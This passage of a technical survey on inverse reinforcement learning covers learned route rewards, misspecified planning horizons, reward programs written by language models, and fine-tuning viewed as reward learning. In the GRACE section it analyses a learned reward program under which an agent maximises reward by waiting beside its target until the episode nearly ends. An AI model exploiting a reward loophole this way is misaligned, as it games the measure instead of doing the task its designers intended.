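|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.0 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −3.7 | −9.1 |
| Enschede | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
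| Nottingham | 0.4 | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Strasbourg | 0.4 | −3.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Syracuse | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | 0.0 |

Of the 20 transfers, 18 lowered accuracy, and the average change was −2.5. The worst loss, 9.1, is larger than the advantage the linear and neural rewards had over the hand-tuned one in the nine-city comparison. In a city without demonstrations, hand-tuned penalties might therefore work better than a reward learned in the wrong place.

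The test behind these losses must have used a reward based on features, not the per-edge parameters. The appendix explains that those parameters are unique to each edge and so can't transfer to another region, and it cites this test as evidence about "other choices" of reward. It doesn't specify whether the reward was linear or neural.

Barnes and colleagues attribute the losses to local preferences. That may be right, but Barcelona's reward loses 9.1 in Syracuse, while Syracuse's reward loses only 0.2 in Barcelona. If different preferences were the only cause, we would expect a noticeable loss in both directions. Trips in Barcelona may leave some weights poorly determined, as could happen if every toll were on a bridge, and those weights may matter more in Syracuse. The same feature may also mean different things on different maps. The test cannot separate these causes.

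### What two weeks of trips can test

The split by date tests whether a reward predicts new trips on known roads. This is a fair test for a navigation app, which will mostly give directions on the same roads next week. It also catches corrections that fit a single odd trip. But both sets come from the same fortnight, so a road closure lasting the whole fortnight would look like a stable preference. Many evaluation trips probably repeat training trips, with the same driver on the same commute.

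Tran and colleagues criticise random splits of trips because the same travellers, destinations and nearby roads can appear in both the training and test data. They recommend withholding whole destinations, regions and road networks from training. For a claim about tolls or closures, they would fit the model to data from before the change and test it on data from afterwards without refitting. They review Zhao and Liang's 2023 work on Shanghai taxis, in which the model predicted routes to destinations withheld from training. That work did not show that the reward would work in another city. As of August 2026, Tran and colleagues found little evidence of transfer across road networks or of correct predictions after real interventions.

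The date split also cannot show how closely the drivers were following the app. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports that over 95 per cent of online-navigation users follow the top-ranked route. A reward learned from such trips partly recovers how the previous route planner ranked routes. Google's trips evidently do not just copy the routes its hand-tuned reward would choose, since that reward reproduces only 43 per cent of them exactly. Some of the difference may be due to live traffic, which the study's travel times left out. Privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trips, so outside researchers cannot check how much of the learned reward came from the app.

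### Changing the algorithm instead

Barnes and colleagues' training algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, assumes that a driver chooses probabilistically among routes for the next H steps and then follows the single best route to the destination. Unlimited H gives maximum-entropy IRL, and H = 1 gives Bayesian IRL, an older method. H = 0 removes the random choices and gives maximum-margin planning, which trains on the single best route.

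With the combined reward class, maximum-margin planning reached an accuracy of .4682, Bayesian IRL .4988, maximum-entropy IRL .5007 and the new algorithm .5030. Chance might explain the difference between the last two (p = .051). Among the three probabilistic methods, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while the choice of reward class changed it by almost 5. Maximum-margin planning was clearly worse, and with a linear reward it fell slightly below the hand-tuned reward it started from.

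In a separate comparison of horizons, H = 10 gave the highest accuracy and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Accuracies for all horizons from 1 to unlimited were within about 0.2 points of one another, so the main benefit was speed. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the small gain in accuracy arose because people plan in detail only for the near future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) extends this idea by letting the planning depth vary from state to state.

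## How far ahead the expert is assumed to plan

The ten-step horizon in the Google Maps study is an assumption about how drivers plan, not about what they want. Every IRL method needs such a *behavioural model*, a rule for how an expert with a given reward would act. Demonstrations can only test the reward class and the behavioural model together, so an error in the behavioural model can cause an error in the learned reward.

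Suppose the commuter can drive straight to the office, where arriving is worth 10, or stop first at a café worth 6 and reach the office one step later. She discounts at γ = 0.5, so she prefers the café route, which is worth 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11. An observer who assumes γ = 0 thinks she considers only her next stop. If no reward in the observer's class ranks a café above an office, none of them explains her trips. The class seems to underfit, although it contains her true reward. A larger class lets the observer explain her choice by valuing the café at 11 and the office at 10, but 5 of the café's 11 points come from the office. If the road from the café to the office closes, an agent with this reward still drives to the café and earns 6, when driving straight to the office would have earned it 10.

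### A longer horizon allows more policies

Assuming the wrong horizon can also help when the learner has few demonstrations. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023, published at AAMAS 2025), Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu argue that such a learner should assume a shorter horizon than the expert's real one. The horizon can be a number of steps or a discount factor γ, since both limit how much distant rewards count. A reward ten steps away keeps 35 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.5.

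Xu and colleagues start their argument by counting policies. At γ = 0, an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They consider a family of rewards that agree on which action that is in every state, so at γ = 0 the whole family produces a single policy. As γ rises, a large reward elsewhere can outweigh the immediate one, and different rewards in the family start to produce different policies. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies the family produces. In an environment built for the proof, with γ close to 1, the set contains at least (|A| − 1)^(|S| − 1) × |S| policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With three actions and four states, that is 32 of the 81 possible policies.

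The count depends on restricting the rewards. If the class allows any value for each state and action, every policy is optimal under some reward even at γ = 0, so a short horizon doesn't rule out any policies.

The more policies a learner can choose from, the more easily it overfits a small set of demonstrations. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, γ̂ the assumed one, N the number of observed state-action pairs, R the largest possible reward and |Π| the number of policies available at γ̂. Xu and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret from the worst starting state is at most

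[2R / (1 − γ̂)²] × √[log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N] + R(γ₀ − γ̂) / [(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)].

The first term is the error from overfitting, which shrinks with more data and grows with γ̂, partly because |Π| grows. The second is the error from planning over too short a horizon, which disappears when γ̂ = γ₀. The sum can therefore be smallest at some γ̂ below γ₀.

The bound is a weak guarantee. With γ₀ = 0.99 and R = 1, no policy can earn a total reward above 100, yet the second term alone is 90 at γ̂ = 0.9. The proof also shows only that *some* reward consistent with the estimated policy is close to the true one, and an algorithm may pick another. In addition, the bound's first term grows with N in the appendix's derivation but shrinks with N in the main text. The evidence for shorter horizons therefore comes mostly from the experiments.

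### The best horizon in four small worlds

Xu and colleagues used four tasks and two learners. Two tasks were plain grids, one 10 by 10 cells with four goals and the other 15 by 15 with six. The other two were 10-by-10 Objectworlds, one with a linear reward and one with a non-linear one. Each state offered nine actions, and the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time. The first learner was a version of Ng and Russell's algorithm that stores a number for each state, with a true γ of 0.99. The second was maximum-entropy IRL with a linear reward and a true horizon of 20 steps. They measured the amount of data as N divided by the number of states, which can exceed 100 per cent because states repeat. They scored each learner by the number of states where its policy chose a different action from the expert's, averaged over ten random worlds per task.

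In all four tasks, with both learners and every amount of data, the best horizon was shorter than the true one. When data were limited, errors first fell as the horizon grew, then rose sharply.

The best horizon was long when there were very few demonstrations, dropped sharply as data increased, and then rose again, whereas the bound suggests that it should only lengthen with more data. Xu and colleagues explain that a long horizon lets the learner extend what it knows to nearby states it hasn't visited, which matters most when it has visited very few states.

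The effect of the horizon also depended on the reward class. With plenty of data, the learner that learned a separate reward for each state did well even at very short horizons, because it could copy the expert's action in each state. The linear learner couldn't do this and made many errors at those horizons.

In practice nobody knows which horizon is best, so the researchers chose it by cross-validation. They withheld a fifth of the demonstrations, tried 20 random values of γ between 0 and 0.99, and kept the one that best predicted the withheld actions. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and better than using the true γ.

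The maximum-entropy tests may exaggerate the benefit of a shorter horizon. The researchers collected new demonstrations for each horizon but kept the total number of demonstrated states fixed, so a shorter horizon came with more starting points. For example, 100 states allow five demonstrations of 20 steps or twenty of 5 steps, and the twenty probably cover the grid better. All the tests also used the training dynamics, so they measure how well a learner handles unvisited states, not whether its reward transfers to a changed environment.

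### Experts who share a reward but not a horizon

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) changed the environment's dynamics in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. They studied experts who want the same thing but discount the future differently, such as intensive-care teams that take patients off ventilators at different speeds.

With a single expert, the learner can fit the behaviour exactly under *any* assumed γ. Let r be the true reward for arriving in a state, γ* the expert's discount factor and V* the value to her of continuing from that state. The reward

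r′ = r + (γ* − γ)V*

produces the same policy at γ as r does at γ*, because r′ + γV* = r + γ*V*. For the café, r′ is 6 + (0.5 − 0) × 10 = 11, as before. This reward depends only on the state, so a state-only class does not prevent the error. But V* depends on the old dynamics, and r′ carries it into the new world.

Observing several experts can narrow the possibilities, as demonstrations under several dynamics can, because the same reward has to explain them all. In Yao and colleagues' smallest world, the agent chooses between a likely move to a final state worth 10 and riskier moves to states worth 6 or 7, each of which leads on to the final state. Under the true reward, moving straight to the final state is best for γ below about 0.43, moving to the state worth 6 is best from there up to about 0.88, and moving to the state worth 7 is best above that. There are four unknown rewards, and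 each expert adds four unknown state values and six distinct equations. Two experts therefore give 12 equations for 12 unknowns, and three give 18 for 16.

The researchers tried discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, only the true combination of discount factors had a reward that reproduced all the policies. With two experts, there was such a reward for every pair of different discount factors, and each pair had its own.

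To test these rewards, Yao and colleagues generated 100 random sets of dynamics and discount factors for each domain. In the smallest world they changed the chances of reaching each state from the start, and in two grid worlds they changed how often the agent slipped. They computed

error = (1/100) Σₙ (Vₙ* − V̂ₙ) / Vₙ*,

where Vₙ* is the true value of the best policy in environment n and V̂ₙ is the true value of the policy that is best for the learned reward. This is regret as a share of the best achievable value. About 40 per cent of the rewards that perfectly explained two experts had an error above 0.5, which means they lost more than half the value on average.

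The researchers also built two algorithms that learn the reward and the discount factors together. One assumes optimal experts and uses linear programming, and the other uses maximum causal entropy. The table gives their errors with three experts, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Smallest world | Near small reward or distant large one | Path along a cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 0.009 ± 0.040 | 0.039 ± 0.117 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
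| Maximum causal entropy | 0.21 ± 0.25 | 0.040 ± 0.065 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Most of these rewards transferred well, though the changes were fairly mild. A simpler linear-programming method, which gave two of the three experts the same discount factor, had an error of 0.213 in the smallest world.

Both algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience but did not recover their exact discount factors. In the smallest world, the maximum-entropy version estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98 for experts whose true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. These estimates were possible because the algorithm matches the experts' behaviour only to within a tolerance, whereas exact equations would have ruled them out.

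### Which mistakes about the expert are harmless

The horizon is only one part of the behavioural model. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model still leave the learner with a sound reward, given unlimited data. Their weaker standard of soundness requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

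The comparison covers three models of how the expert chooses actions. The first assumes that the expert is always optimal. The second, Boltzmann rationality, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The expert makes fewer mistakes when β is higher. The third, maximum causal entropy, adds a weighted bonus for randomness to the expert's reward.

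| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. The Boltzmann model's tolerance of other errors is useful but limited. Suppose the commuter takes the best of three roads on 90 per cent of mornings and each of the others on 5 per cent, although one is nearly as good as the best and the other is terrible. An observer using the Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best road but infers that the other two are equally bad. If the best road closes, the learned reward ranks the terrible road as highly as the good one.

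The observer does worse if the commuter's most frequent choice isn't her best one, perhaps because she has never heard of a new bypass. The observer then infers a reward under which her usual road is the best.

An observer can infer the wrong reward by assuming one standard model of the expert when the expert follows another. Suppose road A gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip, while road B gives 0 and leads to a junction with ten further roads that also give 0. With no discounting and a weight of 1 on randomness, a maximum-causal-entropy expert values the choice at the junction at log 10, or about 2.3, and takes B 79 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann expert would wrongly conclude that B leads to more reward than A.

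### Why a larger reward class does not repair the discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove this for every model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. They prove a similar result for wrong dynamics.

This is because shaping cancels only at the discount factor used in the shaping, as in the earlier detour through s₁. Even if the observer assumes 0.9 and the expert uses 0.89, a large enough Φ gives a reward that fits equally well but makes a pointless detour look worthwhile at 0.89.

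The model fails when the reward class contains two rewards with different best policies, and an expert with the first behaves exactly as the observer expects an expert with the second to behave. Adding rewards to the class cannot fix this, because that pair remains and the additions may create others. Removing rewards can help, but Skalse and Abate's example restricts the class to an extreme degree. If only one transition can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best, so a mistake about it does no harm.

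These proofs require the optimal policies to be exactly right. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give similar policies. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that even very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

### When a wrong horizon helps

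Xu and colleagues' learners did better with the wrong discount factor, which seems to contradict this. But Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so a shorter horizon adds bias and there is no variance for it to reduce. With few demonstrations, the lower variance can help a learner more than the bias hurts it. Skalse and Abate also require a guarantee that covers every reward the observer might infer, whereas Xu and colleagues report the average performance of particular algorithms.

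The two papers also differ in what they evaluate. Xu and colleagues test the reward by planning in the same environment, with the same shortened horizon they used to fit it. A reward that compensates for the error in γ can still produce the right actions there, just as the café reward does at γ = 0. Skalse and Abate ask whether the reward itself is right. A learner that only has to predict the expert in the training environment can therefore treat the horizon as a setting to tune.

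Tuning γ on held-out demonstrations is not enough for transfer. In the café example, γ = 0 and γ = 0.5 can each be paired with a reward that predicts all of the commuter's trips, and their predictions differ only once the road from the café to the office closes.

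## Language models: rewards written as short programs and rewards held in large networks

In the cases so far, learning a reward meant adjusting numbers, such as feature weights, kernel settings or a parameter for each road. Language models have made two other classes of reward practical. One is short programs that a language model writes and revises, and the other is the networks inside language models, which have billions of weights and can score any text.

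### Searching for a program

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) learns a reward as a Python function that takes a state and returns a number. Training cannot adjust a program in small steps as it does a network's weights, so GRACE tries programs and revises them.

In the first phase, a language model reads some of the expert's trajectories and writes a set of candidate programs. Each program should give high values to the expert's states and low values to those of an agent that acts at random.

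The second phase is an evolutionary search. It scores each program r by its *fitness*,

f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))], with D(s) = exp(r(s)) / [exp(r(s)) + π(a|s)].

Here D(s) estimates the probability that state s came from the expert, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action a taken in s. The search chooses programs to revise with probability proportional to exp(f), so better programs are revised more often. For each revision, the language model receives the program's code, some states that the program scored badly and the values the program gave them. The search then keeps the best programs, old or new, and repeats. In the main settings it keeps 20 programs and runs for 100 rounds.

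The third phase trains an agent on the best program and adds the states it reaches to the non-expert examples. This can expose loopholes, because the agent may find high-scoring states that no expert would visit. When a program separates the expert and non-expert examples well but agents still fail to learn from it, the language model receives whole expert trajectories with the reward at each step and rewrites the program so that the reward rises steadily along them.

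### Eight demonstrations per task

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE mainly on BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". They used 20 levels, three of which were new. For each level, a scripted bot supplied about 500 optimal trajectories and an untrained agent supplied another 500. GRACE learned from at most 16 of these trajectories, and the rest formed the test set.

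With eight expert trajectories per level, accuracy on the test set reached 1.0, meaning that the program gave every expert state a higher value than the non-expert ones. This held both when each level had its own program and when one program covered all the levels by reading the instruction. With enough expert trajectories, a single non-expert trajectory was enough for an accuracy of 0.95.

The researchers then trained policies on the programs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared these policies with ones trained on the true reward and ones trained with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a network to tell the expert from the agent and uses the network's output as the reward. GAIL received 2,000 expert trajectories per task because it almost always failed with eight. The table gives success rates after ten million steps.

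| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 trajectories | GAIL, 2,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Go to a door | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Open a door given by its location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| New: put an object between two others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| New: open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
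| New: move two balls to opposite rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One policy for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE matched or beat the true reward on 16 of the 20 levels, and GAIL never beat GRACE. The comparison with GAIL isn't quite even, because GAIL's network took images as input while GRACE's programs read a table of object types and colours.

A learned reward can beat the true one here because the true reward arrives only on success, whereas the programs also reward progress. But these bonuses need not be potential-based shaping, so they can change which policy is best. In one program from Sapora and colleagues, facing the target earns 100 and any other position earns 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the target. An agent that is next to the target but facing away earns 100 if it turns immediately, and the episode ends. If it waits a step before turning, it earns 0.5 + 0.999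 × 100 = 100.4, where 0.999 is the discount factor used in training. The best policy for this program is therefore to wait beside the target until the episode is nearly over. This delay doesn't lower the success rate, because a late success still counts.

### New layouts of familiar tasks

The test and training trajectories came from the same levels. BabyAI generates layouts at random, so the objects were probably in new places, much as in a new Objectworld, but the tasks and dynamics were the same.

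Classifying these states is also fairly easy. Only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as an expert state, so a program just had to distinguish a finished task from the states an untrained agent visited. If that agent never opened a door, a program that rewards opening *any* door would get a perfect score on the key-matching level, but a policy trained on it would often open the wrong one. Sapora and colleagues don't explain the success rate of 0.35 on that level, but they report similar errors on other levels. On a level with two doors, GRACE often generated programs that ignored the order for opening them. On the level with two balls, its programs sometimes rewarded dropping the balls anywhere. A trajectory showing the mistake would have ruled out each of these programs.

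### Brevity or pretraining

Eight demonstrations could be enough to pick out the right short program only if the search tried sensible candidates first. Shortness probably helps, because a short program cannot memorise many details, but it still leaves too many candidates. A single line of 40 characters, with 100 choices for each, allows 10⁸⁰ strings, and even if only a tiny fraction of them run, that is far more than a handful of trajectories could distinguish between.

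The language model draws those candidates from what it learned in pretraining, such as that "red" is a colour and that going to a ball involves getting closer to it. One evolved program accepts "gray" as a spelling of "grey", which the model is unlikely to have learned from the demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues also credit the model's prior knowledge for the small number of demonstrations needed. They wrote the three new levels so that the model could not have seen published solutions, but its pretraining had still covered ideas such as "between" and "matching". A stronger test would replace the words and object types with meaningless codes, or run the same search without a pretrained model.

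Results on simulated robots, whose states are lists of numbers, support the same conclusion. On the one-legged Hopper, GRACE scored 2,143, close to the 2,212 achieved with the true reward. On the much more complex Humanoid, it scored at most 5,921, below the 6,521 that GAIL achieved with 200 trajectories. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggles to reason about long arrays of numbers.

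The Hopper program also shows that readable code can mislead. One comment describes a bonus for when the first sensor reading, x, is negative, as the expert's readings typically are. But the code adds 2 min(0, x), which is a penalty when x is negative, and subtracts 2 max(0, x). Together these terms equal −2|x|, so they reward readings near zero. Both the comment and the code describe where the expert's readings tend to lie, and a different body might need different readings.

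### Text as an environment

Language models can also be the agents whose reward we want to learn. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, and an action appends a *token*, which is a word or part of one. For example, if the state is "The color of the sky", the action "is" changes it to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then completes the sentence. The dynamics are known and deterministic, so only the reward has to be learned.

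These dynamics never change, so nothing like the swapped actions can happen. Each new text also contains the token that produced it, which means that a reward for choosing a token is equally a reward for reaching a text. (An agent that browses the web or runs code does face changing dynamics, but they lie outside the text.)

For a language model, a new environment is a new prompt or a new kind of task. A new prompt formally changes only the starting state, the mildest change in the earlier list. But *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) points out that text has the shape of a tree whose branches never rejoin, so two prompts have no states in common unless one begins with the other. Every state after a new prompt may therefore be unseen, and the learned reward is only as good as the network's predictions for unfamiliar text.

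### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Language models usually learn from demonstrations of good answers through *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts a pretrained model to make the expert's tokens more probable. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that this imitation of the expert is also a form of IRL.

Let Q(s, a) be the network's score for token a after text s, and let V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). The model chooses tokens with probability π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Now treat Q as the long-run value of a token, so that the implied reward is r(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁), with no discounting and V = 0 at the end of the text. An IRL method called inverse soft-Q learning, without its usual penalty on the reward, maximises the expert's total reward minus V(s₀):

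Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀) = Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

The first step only regroups the V terms. The right-hand side is the log-probability of the expert's answer, which supervised fine-tuning maximises. V(s₀) is log Z in the maximum-entropy formula, so fine-tuning is maximum-entropy IRL with a separate reward for every token in every context.

The same equations give log π(aₜ|sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), so the log-probability is a potential-shaped version of the implied reward. It is also the reward that restates the policy in the two-action world. Used alone as a reward, the log-probability favours short answers because every token adds a negative number. If each token has probability 0.5, ten tokens total −6.9 and a hundred total −69.

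Li and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, giving each token the reward log π(a|s) − log π_half(a|s), where π_half is the same model halfway through fine-tuning. The reward is positive if the second half of training made the token more likely. In one example, they changed a correct overtime rate of 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked sum, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

They fine-tuned four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on this reward with the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the final models' answers with those of the models that were only fine-tuned, on three sets of test prompts. The final models won between 55.2 and 66.8 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The table shows the win rates on the test set Arena-Hard.

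| Model | Reward with baseline | Same reward, paid only at the end | Reward without baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 60.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2 | 54.6 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9 | 58.0 | 48.1 |

Without the baseline, further training usually made the models worse, yet that is the version of the reward that the equivalence proof supports. Subtracting the baseline, log π_half, is more than potential shaping, because it also subtracts the reward implied by the half-trained model. The improvement with the baseline therefore comes from a new reward, partly inspired by the proof.

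The experiment provides little evidence about whether the reward itself transfers. The test prompts were new to the policy, but the reward only scored answers to the prompts used in fine-tuning. A direct test would freeze the reward and use it to train a model on prompts from a different kind of task.

### Eight features of an answer

Part of this test is possible with a much smaller reward class for text. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes each answer by eight numbers, which cover helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. The reward is the logarithm of the estimated probability that an answer came from the expert. A logistic model computes this probability from the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, using 44 weights and a constant. A language model with 27 billion parameters supplies the helpfulness and harmlessness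 scores, so the reward class is less simple than the number of weights suggests.

Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 GPT-5.1 answers as demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, and fitted a separate reward for each audience. On held-out prompts, the reward ranked a random GPT-5.1 answer above a random answer from another model 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. They then used the frozen reward to choose the best of 16 answers by that other model. The chosen answer beat a random alternative in only 54 per cent of decided comparisons for adults and 63 per cent for children. Telling two models apart is easier than ranking one model's answers by quality, and the 16 answers were often alike.

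After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 3 billion parameters beat its original version in 79.0 per cent of comparisons. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8 per cent, but training on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8 per cent, so the weights learned for the two scores mattered. The researchers kept refitting the reward as the policy changed, so this result doesn't show that training on a fixed reward would work as well.

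### A small class of rewards instead of demonstrators

In all these experiments, the demonstrations don't fully determine what the learner should learn, so some restriction is also needed. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) ask whether to restrict the demonstrators or the rewards. They treat a whole answer y to a question x as one action, with a reward r(x, y) between 0 and 1. The learner sees one good answer to each of m questions and has to answer new questions from the same source.

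The usual theory of fine-tuning assumes that the demonstrator belongs to a small class of policies. This is demanding when a question has many correct answers, because the class must then describe which of them the demonstrator prefers. Take ten questions with three correct answers each, and suppose the demonstrator picks evenly from some of the correct answers to each question. That leaves seven possible subsets per question and 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible demonstrators, although a single reward covers them all. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the true reward belongs to a known finite class R. If the demonstrations are always optimal, their learner's expected loss of reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

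[16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)] / m.

With a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and 5,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most about 0.053. This bound does not depend on the number of possible answers. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward by up to Δ on average, the bound gains a term proportional to √(Δ log|R| / m).

Maximum likelihood can fail in this setting no matter how many demonstrations it has. Suppose every question can be answered 0 or 1, and there are two candidate rewards. Under the first, only 0 is correct, and under the second, both answers are. If the first reward is the true one, every demonstration is a 0, which is consistent with both rewards. A policy that answers 0 on questions in the demonstrations and 1 on all others ties for the highest likelihood, but it gets every new question wrong.

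Suppose instead that each reward has only one policy, which chooses uniformly at random among the answers that the reward accepts. Suppose also that the true reward accepts 101 answers, a false one accepts 100, and they share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. That answer has probability 1/100 under the false reward's policy and 1/101 under the true reward's policy. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward, and the resulting policy is right 1 per cent of the time.

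The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose hedges across the rewards. With correct-or-incorrect rewards and a demonstrator who is always right, it works as follows:

1. Give every reward in the class a weight of 1.
2. Answer each question with the answer whose accepting rewards have the greatest total weight.
3. After seeing the demonstration, discard every reward that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of every remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer.

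The total weight never rises, because the rewards that accept the learner's answer have at least as much total weight as those that accept the demonstration. But the true reward's weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the starting total |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. With a million rewards, it makes at most 19. In the example with answers 0 and 1, the learner always answers 0, which both rewards accept.

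This guarantee covers only the learner's answers. The learner never chooses a single reward that someone could reuse elsewhere, and Joshi and colleagues argue that demonstrations alone cannot identify the true reward in this setting.

The bound is also impractical for large networks. For a reward network with a billion 32-bit weights, log|R| is about 22 billion, so the bound requires about seven trillion demonstrations for a loss of 0.05. Joshi and colleagues call this way of counting crude, and real networks need far less data. A direct implementation would also need to store a weight for every reward in the class.

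Grid-world experiments in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also showed that a smaller reward class can improve imitation when the learner can practise in the environment. But in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that knowing a class that contains the true reward is not enough in general when a task has several steps and unknown dynamics. Text avoids this problem because its dynamics are known, so a whole answer can be treated as one action. For other environments, Viano and colleagues assume a class that contains the expert's *value function*, the long-run reward of each action if the expert takes over afterwards. Their algorithm also needs the expert to say what to do in the states the learner reaches.

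## Reaching tasks: rewards that are high only where the expert went

Most of the comparisons so far changed the set of rewards the learner could choose from. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave every method the same kind of reward, a small neural network that assigns a number to each state, and changed the training objective, which is the quantity the learner tries to improve when it adjusts the reward. Any of the methods could have learned a reward that rises towards the goal from all sides, but on a simple reaching task only one did. The others learned rewards that were high along the expert's paths and low almost everywhere else.

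### Why maximum likelihood favours the expert's path

Under the maximum-entropy model, fitting a reward R to demonstrations means minimising

loss = −E_expert[R(trajectory)] + log Z.

The first term falls when the demonstrated trajectories get more reward. Z adds up exp(R) over all possible trajectories, so the second term falls when other trajectories get less. In a continuous environment nobody can compute that sum exactly, so most algorithms estimate it from the trajectories of a learner, which is a policy trained on the current reward. Each update then raises the reward where the expert went and lowers it where the learner went. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes the objective as a two-player game in which one player picks the reward that maximizes the gap between the expert's total reward and the learner's, and the other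 picks the policy that minimizes it.

This loss does not require the reward to rise towards the goal. Suppose ten equally long routes lead to a goal and all the demonstrations follow one of them. A reward given only at the goal makes each route's probability 10 per cent. Adding 5 to the demonstrated route's total reward raises its probability to e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94 per cent. The reward with the bonus therefore fits the demonstrations much better under maximum likelihood, even if the expert cares only about the goal.

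An expert who followed the maximum-entropy model would choose at random among the ten routes, and with enough demonstrations the bonus would disappear. But Szot and colleagues' demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which probably vary their routes much less than such an expert would.

### Judging a reward by what a policy learns from it

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to copy the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. BC-IRL uses the error in this copying to train the reward, in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts in the environment and PPO improves its policy on the current reward. The outer loop compares the improved policy's actions with the expert's and adjusts the reward so that the next PPO update brings the policy's actions closer to the expert's.

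Let θ be the policy's parameters and ψ the reward's. With the simplest policy-gradient method, the inner loop computes

θ′ = θ + α E[G ∇ log π_θ(a|s)],

where α is the step size and G is the discounted total of learned reward that follows action a. The outer loss and its gradient are

L = E_expert[(π_θ′(s) − a)²] and ∂L/∂ψ = (∂L/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂ψ).

The last factor measures how a change in the reward would have changed the policy update. It depends on the states the agent visited while exploring, so training also adjusts the reward in those states.

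For example, suppose an agent stands at 0 on a line and makes a single move, and the expert moves to 1. The policy draws its move from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two sampled moves are +0.5 and −0.5. With α = 1, the update changes the mean to ¼[R(0.5) − R(−0.5)]. To bring the mean closer to 1, BC-IRL's outer loop raises R(0.5) and lowers R(−0.5), so the reward starts to rise towards the expert's destination. A maximum-entropy update would lower both, because the learner visited those points and the expert didn't.

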